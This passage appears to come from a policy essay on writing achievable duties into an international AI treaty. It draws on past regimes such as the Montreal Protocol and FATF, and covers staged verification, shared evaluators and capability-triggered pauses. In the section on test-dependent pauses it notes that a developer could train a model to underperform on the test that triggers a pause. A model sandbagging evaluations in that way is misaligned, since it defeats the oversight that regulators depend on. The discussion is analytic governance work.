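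The two sets of ratings differ widely. FATF says countries have made "huge progress" in passing laws and regulations. About three-quarters had satisfactory rules by 2022, up from roughly a third in 2012. Yet 97% of the 120 countries assessed by then had low or moderate ratings for how well banks and other firms prevented these crimes. In 2025 FATF found major or structural deficiencies in how 69% of the places it had assessed investigate, prosecute and convict people for terrorist financing, according to AML Intelligence's *Majority of countries deficient in countering terrorist financing, FATF reports warns* (2025).

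FATF can put a country with serious weaknesses on its "grey list". Kida and Paetzold estimated in a 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper that listing reduces capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. A penalty this strong gets laws passed quickly, but it has been much less successful at producing convictions, which depend on trained investigators and working courts.

If reviewers looked only at laws, most countries would seem to have solved money laundering. Similarly, a reviewer who checked compliance with the Framework Convention by reading statutes would learn little about whether anyone had assessed the welfare software.

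### The ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 has the best record of any regime here. According to the treaty's Ozone Secretariat, the world has phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. Rich countries had to stop producing chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, by 1996. Developing countries had until 2010, and the Multilateral Fund has paid their extra costs of complying since 1991.

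Under the Montreal Protocol, a party that cannot comply despite its best efforts can report itself. A ten-member Implementation Committee then examines the case, and the parties can offer help, issue a caution or suspend some of that party's rights. Russia said in 1995 that it would miss the 1996 deadline. The parties asked for a timetable, donors paid to close the factories, and Russian CFC production ended in 2000. General treaty law has no such procedure for states that try to comply and fail. The committee depends on a good deal of trust, which may be weakening. According to the Ozone Secretariat, a dispute over a committee seat in July 2026 threatened to force the first vote in the Protocol's history.

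The treaty's rules still did not stop one large violation. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that the amount of CFC-11 in the air was falling more slowly than expected. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes since 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Measurements in South Korea and Japan traced 40% to 60% of the increase to eastern China, and investigators from a campaign group found Chinese companies using the gas to make insulating foam. China tightened enforcement, and by 2019 global emissions had returned to about their earlier level.

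National reports alone would have missed this. The scientists didn't need permission to enter a factory because the wind carried the gas to their monitoring stations, but those stations only happened to be in the right place. In November 2026 the parties could not agree on arrangements for new stations in regions that have few. Reported emissions of another gas, HFC-23, also still differ from measured emissions. The parties responded by encouraging states to share data voluntarily and asking for more analysis.

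Since 2016 the Protocol has also limited hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced many of the older chemicals but warm the climate. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that almost all parties have met their first targets. The Fund has approved $174.5 million for plans in 91 countries, or about $1.9 million per country.

Even this fund's budget falls short of its estimated needs. allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reports that an expert panel put those needs at between $1.230 billion and $1.692 billion for 2027–2029. The parties agreed on $695 million, 57% of the lower estimate, and $335 million of that was left over from earlier years. IISD's *Ozone cultivates synergies to tackle environmental challenges* puts the previous three-year budget at just under $1 billion.

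### What the cases have in common

The table compares the regimes. The entries on measurement are judgements, and the results are the most recent official figures where these exist.

| Regime | What a state has to control | Ease of measurement | Funding | Outside check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health regulations | A whole health system | Hard | Donors, mostly late | Voluntary visits | 32% met the duty by 2014 |
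| Resolution 1540 | Laboratories, factories, borders | Hard | Donors, case by case | None | No official figure |
| Chemical weapons laws | Traders and chemical plants | Easy for the text of a law | Free legal help | Reviews of legal texts | 67% have a complete law |
| Chemical weapons destruction | A few stockpiles | Easy | Own budgets, aid for Russia | Constant inspection | All declared stocks, up to 11 years late |
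| Cartagena Protocol | Few applications, varied products | Hard | Project grants | None; a committee reads reports | 39% had never done an assessment by 2014 |
| Aviation audits | Airlines, airports, air traffic control | Moderate | Mostly own budgets | ICAO auditors | Average score 69% |
| Money-laundering reviews | Thousands of banks and other firms | Hard | Mostly own budgets | Officials from other countries | 69% weak on terrorist financing cases |
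| Montreal Protocol | Few producers, many users | Easy | A dedicated fund | Air measurements | 99.5% phased out |

Several of these percentages are similar, but they measure different things. The 69% for aviation is an average audit score, not the share of states that supervise their airlines properly.

The two clearest successes, ozone and the destruction of chemical weapons, both involved few sites and results that outsiders could measure. Eight cases are too few to prove that these features cause success. Four features, each present or absent, can combine in 16 ways, so most combinations never appear. The regimes also differ in other ways. For example, chemical companies developed profitable substitutes for CFCs, but nobody has a profitable substitute for bank secrecy. Governments may also have paid for the ozone fund because they already expected the treaty to work, which is the same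 selection problem that affects studies of who joins a treaty.

Comparisons within one regime are more convincing because the treaty and its members stay the same. Nearly every party to the Chemical Weapons Convention had named an office, two-thirds had passed a complete law, and fewer than half had confirmed an update to it. In FATF's two sets of ratings, countries also score lower on results than on rules. Changes over time, as in Nigeria, add a little evidence, but the countries that invite auditors back may be the ones that are ready to reform. The evidence that states adopt laws more readily than they enforce them is strong. The evidence that funding produces compliance is weaker and comes mostly from the ozone treaty.

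AI does not fit any single row. A cap on frontier training resembles the ozone treaty in that few companies make the chips and few sites can handle the largest training runs. But training leaves no trace in the air, so inspectors could not use atmospheric measurements, the ozone treaty's best check. A cap would also cost the leading states far more than giving up CFCs did. Supervising smaller training runs is closer to supervising banks.

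The Framework Convention's duty to assess AI systems in public services looks most like the duty in the Cartagena Protocol, but it involves thousands of offices instead of a few seed importers. Its results are hard to measure, and the Convention has neither a fund nor outside auditors. If the Convention follows the same pattern, most parties will name an authority and send a report within a few years, many will take a decade or more to pass adequate laws, and nobody will have reliable figures on the quality of the assessments.

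## Writing duties that states can carry out

Treaty drafters decide which governments owe a duty, when it begins and what counts as performing it, but they cannot hire a government's evaluators or pass its laws. The International Health Regulations gave 196 states the same deadline for building very different health systems and provided no fund, so many failures were predictable. Better wording could prevent some of these failures in an AI treaty, though every improvement has drawbacks.

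### Different duties for different states

A treaty can tie each country's duties to its role in making or using AI. The Netherlands is home to the only maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines, Malaysia hosts data centres for foreign companies, and Malawi mostly uses AI that others have built. If all three had to test frontier models, Malawi would fail, and its duty would protect nobody because no frontier developer works there. A country may also have several roles, as the United States does by hosting frontier developers and large data centres and making chips.

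| Role | Main duties | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Hosts a frontier developer | Test models, report incidents, be able to halt a training run | United States, China |
| Makes chips or chipmaking machines | Record each product's serial number and buyer | South Korea, Netherlands |
| Hosts large data centres | Register sites, admit inspectors, make cloud companies identify customers | Malaysia |
| Only uses AI | Assess AI in public services, report chip imports, staff a contact point for incidents | Malawi, Togo |

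A treaty should assign roles to states based on measurable facts, because a list of countries goes out of date. The 1992 climate convention listed the countries with the heaviest duties by name, and China stayed off the list even after it became the world's largest emitter. An AI treaty could instead impose the data-centre duties on a country six months after the AI chips there pass the equivalent of 10,000 H100s.

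States near that line would have a reason to undercount their chips, so the treaty should also rely on suppliers' records. Companies also work across borders. Scher and colleagues describe a company in one country that hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third. Their draft makes each state responsible for the part on its own territory. This division leaves no gap in the law, but each country's agency may see too little of the operation to recognise a violation.

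### Duties that begin in stages

A treaty can include a duty that nobody can yet perform if the duty begins only once the necessary method exists. Scher and colleagues sketch a six-stage path to their agreement, which they call a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation. They give no dates or tests for moving from one stage to the next, so the last column below lists some suggestions.

| Stage | What happens | Possible test for moving on |
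|---|---|---|
| 1 | The American and Chinese leaders promise not to be first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; governments start tracking chips | Each side can account for 90% of its companies' recent chip sales |
| 2 | Secure channels, yearly confidential disclosures about powerful systems, advance notice of large training runs | A year of notices matches what each side's intelligence sees |
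| 3 | Negotiations on limits; trials of ways to verify chip use | A method catches 29 hidden training runs out of 29 |
| 4 | The full agreement takes effect | Inspectors monitor every registered cluster |
| 5 | Research on alignment, misuse and economic disruption | Nobody can write this test yet |
| 6 | Safe development of superintelligence | None needed |

The figure is 29 because a method that catches only 90% of hidden runs would catch 29 in a row less than 5% of the time. Catching all 29 is therefore good evidence that a method catches more than 90%. Showing that the false alarm rate is below 1% would take about 300 honest workloads without an alarm.

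The incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in 2026 resembles a stage-two measure, although they have not agreed to the chip declarations in stage one. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) also puts the easier tasks first. Its proposed chip agreement starts with unique identifiers and a registry, then adds on-chip security features two phases later. Its proposed international agency would run evaluations long before it tried to inspect data centres.

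Staging the duties keeps states from promising what they cannot do, but it also rewards delay. A government that dislikes inspections could refuse to host the trials in stage three, and the harder duties would never begin. To prevent this, the treaty could set a date after which a cruder substitute applies, such as a cap on the speed of data connections between groups of chips. Companies would then have a reason to want the better method to succeed.

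### Shared evaluators

A state without a laboratory can still perform a testing duty if the treaty lets it rely on another state's results. Scholefield and colleagues expect that AI safety institutes would need to recognise each other's evaluations, and cite a proposal for regional institutes to serve countries that have none. Sharing results could also avoid much duplicate testing. If 40 states each tested the same ten new models a year, they would carry out 400 evaluations, but only 20 would be needed if they all relied on two laboratories to test each model.

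Recognition should require the laboratory to disclose its test conditions, answer questions from the states that rely on it and give their courts confidential access to the evidence. Recognition could last a year at a time and depend on whether the laboratory can find a hidden ability in a test model.

Scher and colleagues would go further and have their international technical body do the testing. Governments might receive a summary of the results, but would not have access to models they had not trained. China could then avoid relying on a British laboratory, though the new body would have to recruit from the same small pool of evaluators.

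When laboratories share a test, an error in it can affect all their results. Suppose two laboratories each miss a dangerous ability 20% of the time. Both will miss it 4% of the time if their errors are independent, but 20% of the time if they use the same test and always fail together. The second laboratory should therefore design some of its own tests, even though this costs more.

### Money and training

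If a duty needs staff that a poor country cannot afford, its deadline can depend on when funding arrives. For example, a low-income party might have to set up its supervisor within 24 months of the first payment from the treaty's fund. If the donors paid late, the deadline would be later too, and everyone could see that the donors had caused the delay.

The Montreal Protocol's fund relies on contributions from governments, but an AI fund could also use a levy on chips. Epoch AI's figures imply that the world's stock of AI chips would grow by about 32 million H100-equivalents in 2026. A levy of one dollar on each would raise $32 million and add very little to a price of tens of thousands of dollars. The money would pay for three local specialists and some outside testing in each of several dozen countries. The United States would probably object to an international tax on its companies, however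 small.

Training can begin before any treaty exists. Scher and colleagues recommend recruiting people for monitoring and threat evaluation, finding experts in related fields and paying for trial verification projects that use satellite data. If a fund pays for the training, companies may hire away the people it trains. The fund could reduce this loss by topping up their salaries for a few years, but it could not match a frontier developer's pay.

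States can also use money to win the cooperation of people who would lose from the treaty. After the Cold War, the International Science and Technology Center gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work so that they would not sell their skills. Scher and colleagues suggest similar incentives for AI researchers whose work becomes illegal. They also suggest buying chips from small owners or offering cheap electricity to those who move their chips into monitored buildings.

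### Annexes and reviews

Numbers and test methods belong in an annex that the parties can change without renegotiating the treaty, because a fixed compute threshold weakens as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues' agreement goes further and lets the United States and China amend even the main text for every party by agreeing between themselves. A country like Brazil could ratify one set of duties and later be bound by another.

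States would more readily accept the technical body's power to change an annex if the treaty limited that power. For example, the treaty could let the body change a threshold by up to a factor of ten between reviews and require a vote of all parties for anything larger. National laws should refer to the annex "as amended" so that they update automatically, since many states were slow to update their own copies of the chemical weapons list. Where a constitution forbids this, the state could have six months to pass its own update. A right to opt out of changes would protect sovereignty, but it could also let states avoid limits, as Norway did with the whaling ban.

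Reviews also have to be frequent. Scher and colleagues plan a conference every three years but say the interval may need to be shorter. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, it falls 27-fold between conferences. If it falls tenfold each year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, it falls a thousandfold between conferences. Scholefield and colleagues cite a recommendation to revise thresholds as often as every couple of months. A technical committee could manage that, but a diplomatic conference could not.

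The parties would make better use of the conference by deciding which duties to keep. If the best-equipped states have all failed twice to carry out a duty, the parties could suspend it and require joint research on a workable method instead. Light duties could expire at each review unless the parties renewed them, so that temporary concessions did not become permanent by neglect.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) proposes a five-year moratorium, during which a new organisation would draft the conditions for relaxing it. These would cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the moratorium by two years or end it. None of the eight agreements Finke surveyed had specific criteria for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose, so negotiators have little precedent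 to follow.

Finke would also allow withdrawal on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. MIRI's agreement requires 12 months' notice and the surrender of large chip clusters. Shorter notice might persuade more states to join, but it would give the remaining members little time to react when one left.

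### A framework convention with protocols

Many of these devices could fit into a framework convention, in which states first agree on broad duties and later add detailed protocols. Singapore proposed one on AI safety at the United Nations in September 2026. Its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, said it was too late to ask for a pause and that institutions to set safeguards and standards would help more (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*).

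Villalobos and Maas favour a hybrid in which the convention contains specific duties wherever states already agree and leaves disputed or uncertain matters to protocols. The Basel Convention on hazardous waste did this. It regulated shipments in detail but postponed the question of who pays for damage. An AI convention could require chip registration and incident contacts at once and leave checks on chip use to a protocol. A single broad regime might also prevent a split between one treaty led by the United States and another led by China.

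The main danger is that the protocols arrive too late. The Kyoto Protocol took effect 11 years after the climate convention and the Paris Agreement 22 years after it, though the Montreal Protocol followed its parent convention by only four months. Villalobos and Maas also warn that some governments do no more than vague duties require. They cite the legal scholar Nele Matz-Lück, who argues that choosing a framework convention is already a sign of political stalemate, so the protocols will be hard to negotiate too.

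As a remedy, they propose listing the required protocols in the convention, perhaps with deadlines, and letting the conference of the parties develop basic verification without waiting for a protocol. They would also offer economic rewards such as market access. A deadline can make governments negotiate, but they may still fail to agree. Miotti's compute cap treaty has the same weakness.

Governments could save time by drafting protocols in advance. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) points to the American-led draft on hydrofluorocarbons, which was ready years before governments adopted the Kigali Amendment in 2016. Chatham House recommends settling the core duties first and drafting the rest as modules, so that governments can pick those that fit a crisis. A crisis would make quick agreement more likely, but it might encourage governments to adopt whatever draft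 was available, even if it dealt with a different danger.

Tech Policy Press' *A proposed scheme for international diplomacy on AI governance* proposes starting with a narrower treaty on global catastrophes, whose working groups would write the technical standards. It argues that governments will compromise more easily over a distant risk. That argument is weaker now that AI agents have broken into real government systems.

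Other critics doubt that any such treaty is possible at present. Chatham House itself thinks that US-Chinese competition and companies' control of frontier models make binding coordination on many issues "close to impossible". Some researchers cited by Scholefield and colleagues would rather strengthen existing bodies and voluntary standards. This would be quicker than setting up a treaty, but companies could ignore the standards when complying became expensive.

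### A pause that depends on test results

Scholefield and colleagues' conditional treaty would pause only those large models that AI safety institutes judged too dangerous. Companies already make similar promises. Under the "if-then commitments" described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a developer adds safeguards if a model reaches a stated capability, such as giving novices meaningful help with biological weapons. A treaty would make a government responsible for the response.

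The design works only if the tests are good enough to justify a pause. Scholefield and colleagues cite the researcher Luca Righetti's point that a model can answer hard biology questions without being able to help an amateur make a weapon. Righetti suggests a randomised trial in which only some of the non-experts use the model. Such a trial would be more convincing than a quiz, but it could take months, and its designers would have to find a harmless substitute for the real task.

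When the evidence is unclear, much depends on who has the burden of proof. If developers must prove safety, the treaty becomes a ban, because nobody can prove that a very capable model is safe. If the institutes must prove danger, most models will go ahead. A compromise would be an automatic 60-day pause after a worrying result, which only a majority of the institutes could extend. A real danger would then get immediate attention, and a false alarm would delay a company by two months.

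Finke warns that nobody has defined capability levels that hold up against companies trying to evade them. A developer could train a model to do badly on the test that triggers a pause, so the laboratories would have to keep some tests secret and replace them often. Finke also considers relaxing limits if there have been no AI incidents, but notes that someone who wanted to keep the limits could deliberately cause incidents.

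### AI agents that follow treaties

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes building compliance into the AI systems that governments use. An agent would normally obey its instructions but refuse any action that broke a designated treaty. If an official told it to hide a chip cluster from inspectors, for example, it would check the order against the treaty and decline.

Building treaty rules into AI agents could reduce the need for intrusive monitoring, since states would have less reason to watch everything their rivals' agents did. It could also help states with few lawyers, because the agents would apply the rules in every routine decision. Some developers already train models on written principles, and Scale AI has marketed a military model as trained partly on the laws of war.

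Serious technical, legal and political problems remain, according to the article. Two agents might interpret the same clause differently, so the article discusses applying the Vienna Convention's rules of interpretation or letting a special tribunal make the final decision. It also proposes treating an agent's actions as those of the state that deployed it, so that a government could not blame its software for a breach.

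Even if those problems were solved, a government could keep a second agent without the restriction, or give the forbidden order to a person. Its rivals would need to know which model was running on its chips, and the technology to check this is immature. The article also leaves aside agents that private companies deploy, although companies train most frontier models. Treaty-following agents could help an honest government avoid mistakes, but they are far from replacing inspectors.

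### One duty rewritten

A clause such as "Each party shall ensure that dangerous AI systems are not developed" does not define "dangerous" or specify who must do what by when. Because it requires a result, one secret project could put a diligent government in breach. The version below applies to parties that host frontier developers. Its numbers are starting points for negotiation.

| Element | Draft clause |
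|---|---|
| Actor | The party where the developer has its headquarters acts through its supervisory authority. |
| Trigger | The duty covers any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, or the current figure in Annex A. |
| Required action | The party prohibits all use of the model outside its training and testing team until a recognised laboratory has had it for 30 days, with safeguards off, and completed the tests in Annex B. |
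| Evidence | Within ten days of the tests, the authority reports the training compute, number of attempts, resources allowed and results. A second laboratory repeats a random tenth of the tests. |
| Deadline | The law takes effect within 18 months of ratification, and testing begins within 30. |
| Help | A party may use another party's laboratory. The fund pays for low-income parties, whose deadlines run from its first payment. |
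| Dangerous result | If the model completes a task marked "critical" at least once in ten attempts, the authority halts its use and further training for 90 days. It renews the halt until a recognised laboratory has tried for 30 days to defeat the developer's safeguards and failed. |
| Failure by the party | The party explains a missed deadline within 30 days and agrees a plan. If it then misses the plan's deadline, other parties stop recognising its test reports and block chip exports to the developer. A deliberately false report brings these measures at once. |

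The 10^25 FLOP threshold matches the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, so the EU could use existing law for part of the work. The ban on use before testing applies even within the company, which avoids the dispute over whether the AI Act covers models used only internally. Thirty days of access gives officials much more time than the four days between AISI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra and OpenAI's safety report.

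The halt is deliberately easy to trigger. A model that succeeds 30% of the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, and a model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 65% chance. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs on AISI's Zero Energy range, so it would have met the condition if Annex B had marked that range as critical. The United States would then have had to stop the model's release until a laboratory had tried to defeat its safeguards. A government eager to win the AI race might refuse to stop the release.

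Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that states can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. The rewritten clause depends on this claim because it regulates steps that officials can observe. A government performs its duty if it passes the law, pays for the tests and enforces the halts.

In return, the clause promises much less. It would not cover a dangerous model trained with slightly less than 10^25 FLOP, or a danger that no test in Annex B checks for. Someone could also steal a model before it was tested. People who think superintelligence could kill everyone would also want tests during training and a firm cap. The cap would need a separate article with its own evidence and inspectors.

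### Weak duties and havens

A treaty made up of achievable duties may protect too little, and light rules for minor states may attract the companies that the strict rules were meant to control. A developer could rent a data centre in a country whose only duties were to assess welfare software and answer enquiries, and that country might welcome the investment. Chatham House reports that many developing countries put access to AI infrastructure ahead of writing their own rules, and that middle powers have become somewhat less interested in strict governance.

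Defenders of lighter duties can reply that small states do not have to control frontier AI alone. Hardly any of them make AI chips, so exporting countries can track new chips and supply only registered sites. Exporters could hold back a large order that would take a country past 10,000 H100-equivalents until that country accepted the data-centre duties. Cloud companies could refuse customers who had not identified themselves, and major markets could exclude models trained without the required tests. The small state would only have to admit inspectors and share its customs records.

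These conditions have force because countries depend on foreign technology. Leicht argues in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that middle powers do not want to lose unfettered access to American computing power and models, but uses the point to explain why countries would avoid a process led by China. The United States could use the same leverage to favour its own companies or punish a government for an unrelated dispute. An independent body should therefore decide when a country loses access, and the country should be able to appeal.

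Supply controls also weaken with time. They do little about chips that smugglers have already moved, and China can make some of its own. If efficiency improved threefold each year, a training run that needs 1,000 H100s for a month today would need only 12 four years from now, which is below the 16-chip threshold for monitoring in the strictest drafts. A haven would then need no large data centre, and there would be few chips for customs officers to find. Anyone can also download an open-weight model without importing any chips.

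Access conditions work least well against the states that matter most, because no other country can credibly threaten to cut off the United States' access. Giving Malawi light duties adds little danger while training remains expensive, but doing the same for the United States or China would leave most of the world's frontier development almost unregulated.
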